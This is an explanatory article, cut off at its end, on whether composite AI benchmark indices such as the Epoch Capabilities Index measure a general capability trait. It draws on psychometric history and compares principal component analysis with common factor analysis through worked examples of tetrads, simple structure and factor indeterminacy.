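# Whether a composite capability index built from benchmark scores measures a latent trait

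## What does it mean for a capability index to measure something?

A capability index is a single number that combines an AI model's scores on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. The benchmarks in an index are called its battery. In one prominent index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into what it calls a single "general capability" scale. Developers, forecasters and writers of safety policy use such indices to claim that one model is more capable than another, or that progress has sped up. An index might measure a general capability that each model has to some degree and that produces its scores, or it might be only a weighted average of the tests its makers happened to pick. People who make these claims usually assume the first. Psychologists have argued over the same question about intelligence tests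 for more than a century.

### From a table of scores to one number

Every index starts from a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The scores below come from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page presenting its November 2026 model. FrontierCode and FrontierSWE test coding, AutomationBench tests business workflows, and Terminal-Bench-Science tests scientific research. The last two columns are simple indices calculated from the other four.

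| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 | AutomationBench | Terminal-Bench-Science | Plain average | Average of standardised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1 | 69.9 | 51.4 | 74.6 | 61.25 | 1.27 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1 | 61.2 | 53.9 | 64.8 | 55.25 | 0.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 65.5 | 41.4 | 68.1 | 54.45 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 62.3 | 42.5 | 58.7 | 52.25 | −0.11 |
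| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4 | 56.3 | 31.4 | 52.6 | 43.18 | −1.57 |

The five FrontierCode scores have a mean of 42.18. Their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 31.2, and their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 5.59 points. Standardising a score means subtracting the benchmark's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Fable 5.2's score of 49.1 becomes (49.1 − 42.18) / 5.59 = 1.24, so it is 1.24 standard deviations above the mean of this group.

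Standardising matters because benchmarks come in different units. Anthropic reports one further test in Elo points, the rating system of chess, with values from 1,569 to 1,800, which would dominate the percentages in a plain average. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks*, an analysis of 50 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, uses standardised scores for this reason. Standardising can change the ranking even when all the scores are percentages. The plain average puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the standardised average reverses them. AutomationBench has the widest spread of the four benchmarks, so Gemini's lead there counts for most in the plain average. Doubling AutomationBench's weight in the standardised average puts Gemini ahead again. Each ordering is a correct answer to a slightly different question. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer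 one, and it would also work on a table of completely unrelated scores.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores are related, on a scale from −1 to 1. For two benchmarks, it is the average, over the models, of the product of their standardised scores. It is high when the models that do well on one also do well on the other. A rank correlation does the same with the models' positions in the ranking, ignoring the size of the gaps. FrontierCode and FrontierSWE correlate at 0.90 in this table. All six correlations are positive, ranging from 0.62, between FrontierSWE and AutomationBench, to 0.94, between FrontierSWE and Terminal-Bench-Science, but five models, three of them from one company, are far too few to establish anything.

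People want a single number combining many benchmarks for a practical reason: no one benchmark can track progress for long. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the leading models all score near the top and the test can no longer be used to tell them apart. R&D World reported that in 2026 Anthropic described the science benchmark GPQA Diamond as saturated, with its Mythos 5 model scoring 94.1, and planned to stop reporting scores on it.

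The other problem is missing scores. Anthropic's page covers fourteen benchmarks but has no score for Gemini 4 Carbon on seven of them. The gaps also aren't random. The textbook chapter *Data* gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that grew over time, so older models were tested on 713 or 880 problems and newer ones on 1,055. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, presents its method as a solution to both problems. The method "stitches" many benchmarks onto one scale, so that two models can have comparable scores even if they weren't run on the same tests.

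### Summary, predictor, trait

The phrase "general capability score" runs together three claims, which need different evidence.

The summary claim is that the index captures most of the information in the battery's table of scores. It can be checked from the table alone, by using each model's index value to predict its score on each benchmark and comparing the predictions with the real scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a very good match for the ECI. A composite can be useful even when it fails this check. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, give the example of the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's condition. Doctors chose the signs because each one matters, so the signs need not correlate or reflect a single hidden quantity.

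The predictor claim is that the index forecasts results outside the battery, such as scores on a new benchmark or performance in real work. The evidence for this claim is a record of successful forecasts on material not used to build the index. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe an employer who doesn't care whether applicants can manipulate blocks but gives them a block test because the score predicts something he does care about. He needs a correlation and a description of the people he tested, but not a theory of what the test measures. However, his correlation holds only for applicants and jobs like those he has already studied.

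Claiming that an index measures a latent trait is stronger than claiming that it forecasts well. A latent trait is an unobserved property of models that is supposed to produce their scores on many benchmarks. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) uses the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's definition of validity, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results, so correlation with the attribute is not enough. If "general capability" turned out to be a bundle of independent abilities, no index could measure it, even one that forecasts well.

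Cronbach and Meehl use the thermometer to illustrate what counts as evidence for a trait. People began with a rough sense that some objects feel hotter than others. The expansion of mercury agreed with that sense, and different observers read it alike. It also made physical regularities clearer, since samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading. Later, the kinetic theory explained why heat expands mercury. By then, the thermometer had replaced the human sense of heat against which it was first checked. Truong and Koyejo observe that AI evaluation often has scores without that deeper understanding of what connects them to an underlying property.

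An index can summarise benchmark scores and predict new ones even if it doesn't measure a latent trait. Epoch AI illustrates this with two hypothetical worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities and improving one doesn't improve the others, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds. In either world, a single number would summarise the scores, and it would also predict results on a new benchmark if that benchmark tested something developers had been working on.

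The two worlds differ when a developer specialises or when a task turns up that nobody trained for, so the trait claim matters in practice. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a school counsellor, who has to forecast behaviour in "diverse or even unique situations" for which no one has computed a correlation, and so has to rely on some idea of what the test measures. Someone who uses a capability index to judge what a model will do in an unfamiliar setting is in the same position as the counsellor rather than the employer.

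### Spearman and the positive manifold

The argument from correlated scores to a general trait begins with the English psychologist Charles Spearman. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, tested 24 children at a village school on how finely they could tell apart musical pitches, shades of light and weights. Three people graded the same children's intelligence. Of the nine correlations between a sensory test and an intelligence grading, every one was positive, with an average of 0.38. At a preparatory school he compared class rankings in four subjects with pitch discrimination and musical talent:

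| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Psychologists now use the term "positive manifold" for this pattern, in which all the tests in a battery correlate positively with one another. The pattern isn't guaranteed. Students who spent more time on Latin might have done worse in mathematics, and a good ear for music might have been unrelated to either subject.

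Spearman wanted to know whether the thing that the intelligence gradings had in common was also the thing that the sensory tests had in common. Errors of measurement weaken any correlation that a researcher observes, so he corrected for them. In the village school the intelligence gradings correlated with one another at 0.55 on average and the sensory tests at 0.25. He divided the correlation between the two groups by the geometric mean of the correlations within them:

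$$\frac{0.38}{\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.25}} \approx 1.0$$

A corrected correlation of 1 would mean that the two common elements coincide completely. He checked the figure with another formula, found the same result at the preparatory school, and concluded that different branches of intellectual activity correlate because they are "all variously saturated with some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He drew further support from the order of the correlations in the table, which never rise down a column or along a row, with one small exception (mathematics correlates slightly more with music than with pitch). A single influence, strong in classics and weaker in music, would produce this pattern.

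Spearman's reasoning was remarkable given how little data he had, but a corrected correlation from 24 children is much less exact than it looks. A deeper difficulty is that whatever produces a correlation need not be a trait. Spearman held that a correlation too large for chance shows "something common" to the two series, and he illustrated this with two investors whose fortunes move together because they own shares in the same company. Their fortunes are linked by that shared investment rather than by a trait such as shrewdness. Spearman knew that his method could not identify the common element, and left that as "a later and very different task".

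AI benchmarks show a positive manifold too. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its collection. Inferring from these correlations that each model has a general capability is the same inference Spearman made, and it needs the same scrutiny.

### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl gave psychologists the term "construct validity" for that scrutiny. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety or mathematical ability, that researchers postulate and assume is reflected in test performance. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies the idea to language models, describes construct validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. The question arises whenever no external criterion can settle it, as is usually the case with general capability.

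Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguished two kinds of validity evidence. Convergent validity requires that different tests of the same construct agree. Discriminant validity requires that they agree less with tests of other constructs. Suppose two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.9, which is convergent evidence. If each also correlates at 0.9 with every coding benchmark, these correlations give no reason to infer a distinct mathematical ability. If they correlated at only 0.5 with the coding benchmarks, the case for a separate mathematical ability would be much stronger. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that if a mathematics benchmark correlates no better with another mathematics benchmark than with a history quiz, both may be measuring a general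 ability to do well on benchmarks.

Some tests have failed to measure the distinct trait they were designed to measure. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, recognition of mental states) correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the corresponding part of an ordinary test of mental alertness. These correlations gave no evidence of a distinct social intelligence.

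Desai and colleagues found a modern counterpart when they ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. One of these, BBQ, is a set of questions intended to reveal social bias. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. The ranking of models by accuracy on BBQ resembles their ranking on reasoning benchmarks more than their ranking on other bias benchmarks.

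Campbell and Fiske also warned that every test combines a trait with a method of testing it, so two tests can agree because they share a method. Desai and colleagues checked this on benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests). Two benchmarks correlated more when they shared a concept or a scoring format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another language model, but sharing a format had about twice the effect. A battery of mostly multiple-choice tests could therefore show a strong positive manifold partly because the tests share a format.

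If mathematics and coding benchmarks fail to separate, that counts against mathematical ability and coding ability as distinct constructs, but it is what we would expect if there were one general trait. The general trait also needs discriminant evidence, because the index might instead reflect a shared test format or the size of the models. An index that could not be told apart from a list of model sizes would still summarise the table and might still predict new scores, but it would give no reason to believe in a separate trait called capability.

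## How does a first principal component differ from a common factor?

Researchers have two standard ways of reducing a set of benchmark scores to a single dimension. Principal component analysis computes a weighted sum of the scores. Common factor analysis posits an unobserved variable and checks whether it could have produced the correlations between the benchmarks. Both methods give each benchmark a loading, and the two sets of loadings are often so similar that people compute one kind and interpret it as the other. Kearns notes that social scientists who study language models have adapted factor models, while computer scientists have used principal components. The difference matters to anyone who claims that an index measures a trait, because a common factor is a hypothesis about where the scores came from, which may be false, while a component can be calculated from any table of scores.

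### The first principal component

The statistician Harold Hotelling set out the method in *Analysis of a complex of statistical variables into principal components* (1933). Take p benchmarks with standardised scores, so that each has a variance of 1. Let x be one model's list of p scores, w a list of p weights, and R the table of correlations between the benchmarks. R has 1s down its diagonal, because every benchmark correlates perfectly with itself. The model's weighted sum is w′x = w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ, and the variance of this sum across models is w′Rw. Bigger weights would always produce a bigger variance, so the method requires the squared weights to add up to one. The first principal component uses the weights that solve

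$$\max_{w}\; w'Rw \quad \text{subject to} \quad w'w = 1$$

The solution is the leading eigenvector of R. An eigenvector is a list of weights w that multiplying by R only rescales, so that Rw = ℓw. The number ℓ is the eigenvalue, and the leading eigenvector is the one with the largest eigenvalue. That eigenvalue equals the component's variance. Since p standardised benchmarks have a total variance of p, the component's share of the total is ℓ/p. Each benchmark's loading is its weight multiplied by √ℓ, and this equals the benchmark's correlation with the component.

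Every correlation table has a largest eigenvalue, so every battery of benchmarks has a first principal component, and no pattern of scores could be evidence against its existence. Even if four benchmarks were completely unrelated, chance correlations in a real sample would give the first component slightly more than 25% of the total variance. The size of this share is informative about the correlations in the table, but it doesn't test any claim about what produced the scores.

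### The common factor

The model with one common factor is an equation for each benchmark's score:

$$x_i = \lambda_i f + e_i$$

Here f is the model's value on the common factor, standardised like the scores, and λᵢ is the benchmark's loading. The remainder eᵢ is unique to the benchmark. The hypothesis is that these remainders are uncorrelated with f and with one another. If a benchmark has a loading of 0.8, the factor accounts for 0.8² = 64% of its variance, and the other 36% is unique variance.

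L. L. Thurstone's *The Vectors of Mind* (1934) introduced the word "communality" for the share of a test's variance that comes from common factors, and distinguished it from reliability. Reliability covers everything except chance error, so it includes skills that only one test requires. If the benchmark in the example had a reliability of 0.9, then 26% of its variance would come from real differences specific to that benchmark, such as familiarity with one programming library, and 10% would be noise. The factor model treats both as unique variance.

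Since the remainders are uncorrelated, two benchmarks can correlate only through f, and their correlation must equal the product of their loadings. For the whole table, this gives

$$R = \lambda\lambda' + \Psi$$

where Ψ has the unique variances on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. It follows that among models with the same value of f, no two benchmarks should correlate. Psychometricians call this condition local independence (strictly, they require full statistical independence, which is the same thing if the scores are normally distributed). Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, list it among the assumptions that people make, usually without testing them, when they add up benchmark items into a score. Two coding benchmarks built from the same software projects could easily break it. A model that had seen those projects in training would do well on both, whatever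 its value on f.

With four benchmarks, the hypothesis has a consequence that anyone can check with a pocket calculator:

$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = r_{13}\,r_{24} = r_{14}\,r_{23}$$

All three products equal λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄, so they equal one another. The differences between them are called tetrad differences, and psychologists say the tetrads "vanish" when these differences are zero. The differences are small in Spearman's table of school subjects, where the products for classics, French, English and mathematics are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47.

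The number of such restrictions grows quickly with the number of benchmarks. With four benchmarks, four loadings must reproduce six correlations, which leaves two restrictions. With twelve benchmarks, twelve loadings must reproduce 66 correlations, which leaves 54. With three benchmarks, there are as many loadings as correlations, so there are no such restrictions and one factor will fit almost any three positive correlations.

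A disadvantage of the factor model is that a common factor, unlike a component, can't be computed exactly from the observed scores. The encyclopedia entry *Factor Analysis* (2004) calls components determinate, meaning that they are linear functions of those scores, and common factors indeterminate. *Common Factor Analysis versus Principal Component Analysis* (de Winter and Dodou, 2016) explains why. With one common factor and p unique parts, each model has p + 1 unknown values but only p scores, so the data can determine the loadings but not a model's value on f. The psychologist Louis Guttman pressed this problem hardest.

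### When the loadings converge

Suppose that every pair of benchmarks in a battery has the same correlation r. All the benchmarks then get the same weight, and the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (p − 1)r. The loadings are

$$\text{component: } \sqrt{\frac{1+(p-1)r}{p}} \qquad\qquad \text{factor: } \sqrt{r}$$

| Battery | Component loading | Factor loading | Component's share of variance | Communality |
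|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 benchmarks, r = 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 44% | 25% |
| 12 benchmarks, r = 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 81% | 79% |

The component loading is higher because each benchmark is correlated with a sum that includes it. The squared component loading is r + (1 − r)/p, where the second term comes from the benchmark's unique variance. That term is large in a battery of four weakly related benchmarks and almost disappears in a battery of twelve strongly related ones. De Winter and Dodou give a more general formula for batteries with several equal groups of benchmarks.

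In the small battery, multiplying two factor loadings gives the correlation in the data, 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. Multiplying two component loadings gives 0.44, which is much too high. If we subtract the component from the scores, the residuals of any two benchmarks correlate at −0.33, because the component has absorbed unique variance that the benchmarks never shared.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports a case close to the second row of the table. Across 96 model configurations scored on twelve benchmarks, the mean correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance. The formula gives 81%, and the small gap probably arises because the 0.79 is an average of rank correlations. In a battery like this one, the component loadings and factor loadings are almost the same.

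Component and factor loadings converge because the variance unique to each benchmark averages out when many benchmarks are summed, whatever produced the correlations. Twelve benchmarks could also correlate at 0.79 in Epoch AI's "contingent" world of many separate abilities, and their component loadings would still be 0.90. So agreement between the two methods is not evidence that the shared variance comes from a single ability.

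### A large component without a single factor

Consider a battery of two maths and two coding benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.8 within each pair and 0.4 across the pairs.

| | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Coding 1 | Coding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Maths 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coding 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Coding 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

Each row of the correlation matrix sums to 2.6, which is the largest eigenvalue. The first component therefore accounts for 2.6/4 = 65% of the variance, and every benchmark loads on it at √0.65 = 0.81. Because all the correlations are positive and one component dominates, someone reporting on this battery could easily claim to have found a strong general capability.

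The tetrads rule out a single common factor. The product of the two within-pair correlations is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while the product of two cross-pair correlations is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A single factor would make these products equal, whatever the four loadings were. If we still use one factor with equal loadings, the best fit is a correlation of 0.53 for every pair, which is much too low for the two maths benchmarks and too high for maths with coding.

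A different battery of four benchmarks could have six correlations that really are all 0.53. Each row would again add up to 2.6, so the first component would again account for 65% of the variance, with the same loadings of 0.81. A single common factor would fit this second battery perfectly. Someone who saw only the first component's loadings and share of variance couldn't tell which battery had one common factor and which had two.

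Failed tetrads show that the correlations need more than one common factor, but one of those factors may still be general. Thurstone thought investigators drew two wrong conclusions from such failures. Those who wanted to prove that general intelligence exists would blame the tests for measuring more than one thing, and those who wanted to disprove it would declare that there was no general factor.

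### A change of battery

Suppose a third maths benchmark replaces one of the coding benchmarks, and the correlations stay at 0.8 between maths benchmarks and 0.4 between maths and coding. The remaining coding benchmark's loading on the first component falls from 0.81 to 0.59, even though the benchmark and the models tested on it are the same. The maths loadings rise from 0.81 to 0.91, and the component's share of the variance rises from 65% to 71%.

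The change would matter to a developer because it can separate models that previously tied. If one model is one standard deviation above average on every maths benchmark and average at coding, and another has the opposite profile, they tie on the first component of the old battery. On the first component of the new battery, the maths specialist scores 1.62 and the coding specialist 0.35. The coding benchmark now has 18% of the total weight, less than the 25% it would have in a plain average, because the method gives more weight to benchmarks that correlate strongly with many others in the battery. Splitting one maths benchmark into several parts could have the same effect.

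The factor model behaves differently, but its result still depends on the choice of benchmarks. In the new battery, all three tetrad products are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so a single factor fits perfectly, with loadings of 0.89 for maths and 0.45 for coding. The old battery failed the same test. The new one passes because it has only one coding benchmark, so any variance particular to coding counts as unique variance. The remaining factor looks general but is a maths factor. A battery of three coding benchmarks and one maths benchmark would also pass, and its "general" factor would be a coding factor.

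Thurstone used this argument against Spearman. He pointed out that a psychologist can easily assemble several batteries, each with its own single common factor, and that the tetrad test fails when tests from different batteries are mixed. He asked which of those factors should be called general intelligence. Spearman used a set of perceptual tests as the reference, but Thurstone replied that this choice was "statistically arbitrary", since verbal or arithmetical tests would serve equally well. He also thought that many published successes of the tetrad test occurred because researchers had chosen tests with only one thing in common or had discarded the ones that didn't fit.

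Tetrad differences that are clearly nonzero refute the hypothesis that the battery has a single common factor. If the differences are zero, the battery has one common factor, but that factor may be narrow, and the only way to find out how general it is is to test a wider range of benchmarks.

### Thurstone's case for analysing shared variance

In *Multiple Factor Analysis* (1931), Thurstone allowed any number of common factors, because real test batteries usually contained what Spearman called group factors, which affect some tests but not all. With three uncorrelated factors, the correlation between tests a and b is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃, where a₁ is test a's loading on the first factor, and so on. Thurstone still put 1s on the diagonal of the correlation table and deliberately ignored the specific factors. By the time of *The Vectors of Mind*, he had decided that the diagonal should contain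 the communalities.

The two methods differ in computation only in how they treat the diagonal of the correlation table. De Winter and Dodou show that principal component analysis extracts eigenvectors from the table as it stands, while factor analysis first subtracts the unique variances from the diagonal, which leaves the communalities. Because the communalities are unknown, one common procedure starts with rough estimates, computes the loadings, uses these to improve the estimates, and repeats until the values barely change.

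In the battery with two maths and two coding benchmarks, the communalities are all 0.8. With 1s on the diagonal, the four eigenvalues are 2.6, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2, and it takes four components to reproduce the table exactly. With the communalities on the diagonal instead, the eigenvalues become 2.4, 0.8, 0 and 0. Two factors are now enough, because the two smallest components contained only unique variance. Thurstone stated the general rule that the smallest number of common factors that can account for the correlations is the rank of the table with communalities on the diagonal, meaning the number of its eigenvalues that aren't zero. Vanishing tetrads are the special case of rank one. In real data, as he acknowledged, chance errors keep every eigenvalue away from zero, so researchers have to judge which ones are small enough to ignore.

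Zhu and Kearns both make versions of this argument about AI benchmarks. Zhu prefers factor analysis because principal components mix the variance that benchmarks share with the variance unique to each, while validity concerns only what they share. Kearns says components explain all the variance "greedily" and argues that this makes them less suitable for estimating capabilities that carry over to new tasks.

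### Simple structure and the box problem

Analysing only the shared variance still leaves a choice open. In 1931 Thurstone pictured each test as a point on the surface of a sphere, with the correlation between two tests equal to the cosine of the angle between their points. The correlations fix the points relative to one another, but they don't determine where to draw the axes, and the axes are the factors. For the battery of two maths and two coding benchmarks, three sets of factors reproduce all the correlations exactly:

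| | One general factor and a maths-versus-coding contrast | Two factors that correlate at 0.5 | One general factor and two group factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each maths benchmark | 0.77 general, 0.45 contrast | 0.89 maths, 0 coding | 0.63 general, 0.63 maths group |
| Each coding benchmark | 0.77 general, −0.45 contrast | 0 maths, 0.89 coding | 0.63 general, 0.63 coding group |

These descriptions fit the data equally well, so fit can't be used to choose between them. Thurstone compared the choice to describing the motion of a particle, which a physicist may represent with one arrow or with several along the x, y and z axes, whichever is convenient. He still wanted a rule for choosing the axes, and he settled on simple structure, which means that each test should have substantial loadings on few factors and loadings near zero on the rest. By this rule, the second description in the table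 above is preferable.

His reason was that the factors should stay the same when the battery changes. Thurstone and Thurstone (1941), in *Factorial Studies of Intelligence*, call it a fundamental requirement that a test's loadings stay the same "when it is merely moved from one battery to another", as long as the same population takes both. The example with the extra maths benchmark meets this requirement. The maths benchmarks load at 0.89 on the maths factor before and after the swap. The coding benchmark's correlation with that factor is 0.89 × 0.5 = 0.45 in the old battery, the same as its loading in the new one. By contrast, every loading on the first component changed.

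The Thurstones added the condition that both batteries must define each factor clearly, with some tests that involve it and others that don't. In the example, the coding factor disappears from the new battery because factor analysis needs at least two tests of an ability to recover it, and the new battery has only one coding benchmark.

The Thurstones checked this requirement on eighth-grade children in Chicago. One group took sixty tests, and a smaller group later took 21 tests that were essentially the same as ones in the first set. The tests that loaded highly on a factor in one battery also did so in the other. This was a fairly easy trial, since they had picked and edited the 21 tests to be clean measures of the factors, but tests that look almost alike did load on different factors. Ticking the right synonym on a printed list loaded at 0.68 on verbal comprehension and 0.02 on word fluency,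 while writing down synonyms from memory loaded at about 0 on comprehension and 0.51 on fluency.

A general factor remained under this method. The Thurstones' six main abilities correlated with one another, and one second-order factor accounted for most of those correlations. Reasoning correlated with that factor at 0.84 and spatial ability at only 0.34. The Thurstones interpreted the factor tentatively. They had no objection to an intelligence quotient as an average of several tests, but they objected to treating it as a basic unity because they considered it "nothing more than a composite of many functional unities".

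Abilities have no known true values against which to check a factor analysis, so Thurstone also tested the method on boxes. For his 1947 textbook, his laboratory measured the length, width and height of thirty boxes and calculated 26 quantities from each set of measurements. R Documentation's help page *Box26* lists the quantities, which include length times width, the ratio of length to height, and the diagonal of a side. A researcher who saw only the correlations between these quantities would have to discover that three dimensions lay behind them. The factors first extracted from the correlations don't correspond to length, width and height, but rotating the axes towards simple structure recovers those dimensions.

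The boxes suit the method unusually well. Of the 26 quantities, 24 leave out at least one of the three dimensions, so the data contain simple structure by construction. By contrast, a benchmark in which a model must read a specification, plan the work and write the code may draw on every ability in the battery. The box quantities also have almost no unique variance, so suitably rotated principal components recover the dimensions too. *Evaluation of factor analytic research procedures by means of simulated correlation matrices* treats the box problem as a single demonstration, valuable because the right answer was known. Ertel (2013), in *Factor analysis*, calls the principle of simple structure "erroneous from the beginning". The case for invariance doesn't depend on Thurstone's rule being right for every battery, but choosing between the three descriptions in the table does require some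 such rule.

### Are the two methods interchangeable in practice?

Many researchers have found the whole dispute overblown. de Winter and Dodou recount the debate that the psychologists Wayne Velicer and Douglas Jackson set off in 1990 by recommending components. Velicer and Jackson argued that the two methods give similar results, and that components are simpler, quicker to compute and uniquely determined by the data. Components also never produce the impossible values that sometimes turn up in factor analysis. If one benchmark correlates at 0.8 with each of two others, and those two correlate at 0.5, a single factor would need a squared loading of 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.28 on the first. A benchmark can't share 128% of its variance with anything. (A defender of factor analysis would answer that the absurd value is useful, because it warns the researcher that the hypothesis is wrong.)

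There is substantial evidence that factor scores and component scores are interchangeable. In one set of simulations by Velicer and a colleague, they correlated at 0.98 on average. Arthur Jensen, who spent much of his career studying the general factor of intelligence, often ran both analyses on the same data and reported never finding more than "an iota of difference". The formula predicts this close agreement for a long battery with high and fairly even correlations, like Zhu's twelve benchmarks.

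Critics replied that the favourable studies had mostly used such batteries. One of the earlier comparisons had 36 variables. When Scott Snook and Richard Gorsuch tried smaller sets in 1989, the component loadings were substantially too high. In 1993 the psychologist Keith Widaman, in *Common Factor Analysis Versus Principal Component Analysis*, disputed Velicer and Jackson's claims that component and factor solutions are similar, that they diverge only when a researcher extracts too many dimensions, and that they generalise equally well. In one of his cases, two factors correlated at 0.5, and each had true loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The component loadings were 0.77, 0.77 and 0.71, and the two components correlated at only 0.32.

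The distortion in Widaman's example would mislead someone building an index. A benchmark with a true loading of 0.4 shares 16% of its variance with the factor, and one with a loading of 0.8 shares 64%, but their component loadings make them look almost equally good. The components also make the abilities look more separate than they are. A later paper, *On Common Factor and Principal Component Representations of Data*, concludes that nobody should use principal components to study latent structure. One of its reasons is that component loadings don't determine the correlations they came from, as with the two batteries above that shared a 65% component.

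de Winter and Dodou ran their own simulations and found something in favour of each side. The component loadings were more stable than the factor loadings, which is a real advantage when data are scarce. But they tracked the true loadings poorly when the loadings within a factor were unequal, or when the researcher extracted too many or too few dimensions. A developer who publishes one number for a battery with several common factors has extracted too few.

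## Do the scores determine where a model stands on a common factor?

Suppose the tetrads vanish in some battery and one common factor reproduces all the correlations exactly. The benchmark scores still don't determine how much of the factor each AI model has. Many different sets of factor values fit the same scores and loadings equally well, a problem psychometricians call factor indeterminacy. Its size depends on the number of benchmarks and how strongly they load on the factor.

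### Wilson's objection to Spearman

Spearman's fullest account of his theory of a general intelligence factor, g, is his 1927 book *The Abilities of Man*. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) traces the indeterminacy debate to a review of that book by the mathematician E. B. Wilson, who noticed in 1928 that more than one set of values could serve as g. This is because each test-taker has one more unknown value than scores, as the previous section explained.

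Testing more people doesn't help, since the same is true of each new person. Steiger (1994) stresses in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's* that this is not a sampling problem. It would remain even if we knew the population correlations exactly.

Beauducel and Hilger (2014), in *Extending the debate between Spearman and Wilson 1929*, recount the exchange that followed. Spearman proposed adding one test with no unique variance, whose scores would reveal g directly. Wilson replied that in that case "we may throw away all our scaffolding" and identify g with the test. Likewise, if one AI benchmark had no unique variance, its score would be the capability index, and the other benchmarks would be unnecessary.

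### How far apart can two admissible factors be?

In 1955 Guttman put a number on the problem. In the one-factor model, each score is xᵢ = λᵢf + eᵢ. The best linear estimate of f gives each benchmark a weight proportional to λᵢ/(1 − λᵢ²), so benchmarks with high loadings and little unique variance count for most. Putting the model's equation into this weighted sum gives

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i x_i}{1-\lambda_i^2} = S f + \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i e_i}{1-\lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{where } S=\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i^2}{1-\lambda_i^2}$$

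Since f has a variance of 1, the term Sf has a variance of S². Each eᵢ has a variance of 1 − λᵢ², and the eᵢ are uncorrelated, so the variance of the last term is Σλᵢ²/(1 − λᵢ²), which is S again. The squared correlation between f and its best estimate is the share of the variance that comes from f:

$$\rho^2 = \frac{S^2}{S^2+S} = \frac{S}{1+S}$$

Dividing the weighted sum by 1 + S puts the estimate, f̂, on the right scale, with a variance of ρ². The other 1 − ρ² of the factor's variance has no linear relation to the scores. Let s be any standardised list of numbers, one for each AI model, that is uncorrelated with every benchmark. It could come from a random number generator. Now construct two factors:

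$$f' = \hat f + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; s \qquad\qquad f'' = \hat f - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; s$$

Both factors have a variance of 1, and both correlate with each benchmark at exactly λᵢ. If we subtract either factor's contribution from the scores, the remainders are uncorrelated with that factor and with one another, so both factors meet every requirement of the factor model. The correlation between them is ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1, the lowest possible for two factors that meet these requirements.

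| Battery | S | ρ² | Lowest correlation between admissible factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 benchmarks, loadings of 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 12 benchmarks, squared loadings of 0.79 | 45.1 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

A correlation of 0.14 is low enough for f′ and f″ to rank models differently. Suppose AI model A scores one standard deviation above average on all four benchmarks in the small battery, and model B is exactly average on all of them. Their estimated factor values are 1.14 and 0. If s happens to be +1 for A and −1 for B, their values are 1.80 and −0.65 on f′, but 0.49 and 0.65 on f″. B therefore ranks above A on f″, a factor that fits the correlations perfectly, even though A beats B on every benchmark. In the same example with the twelve benchmarks, A stays far ahead on both factors, with 1.25 to B's −0.15 on f′ and 0.95 to 0.15 on f″.

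When ρ² is 0.5, two admissible factors can be uncorrelated. *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) treats 50% shared variance between the estimate and the factor as the minimum, and 80% or 90% as a more reasonable standard. Reaching 90% requires an S of 9, which takes four benchmarks with loadings of 0.83 each, or 27 with loadings of 0.5 each.

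### Strongly correlated AI batteries

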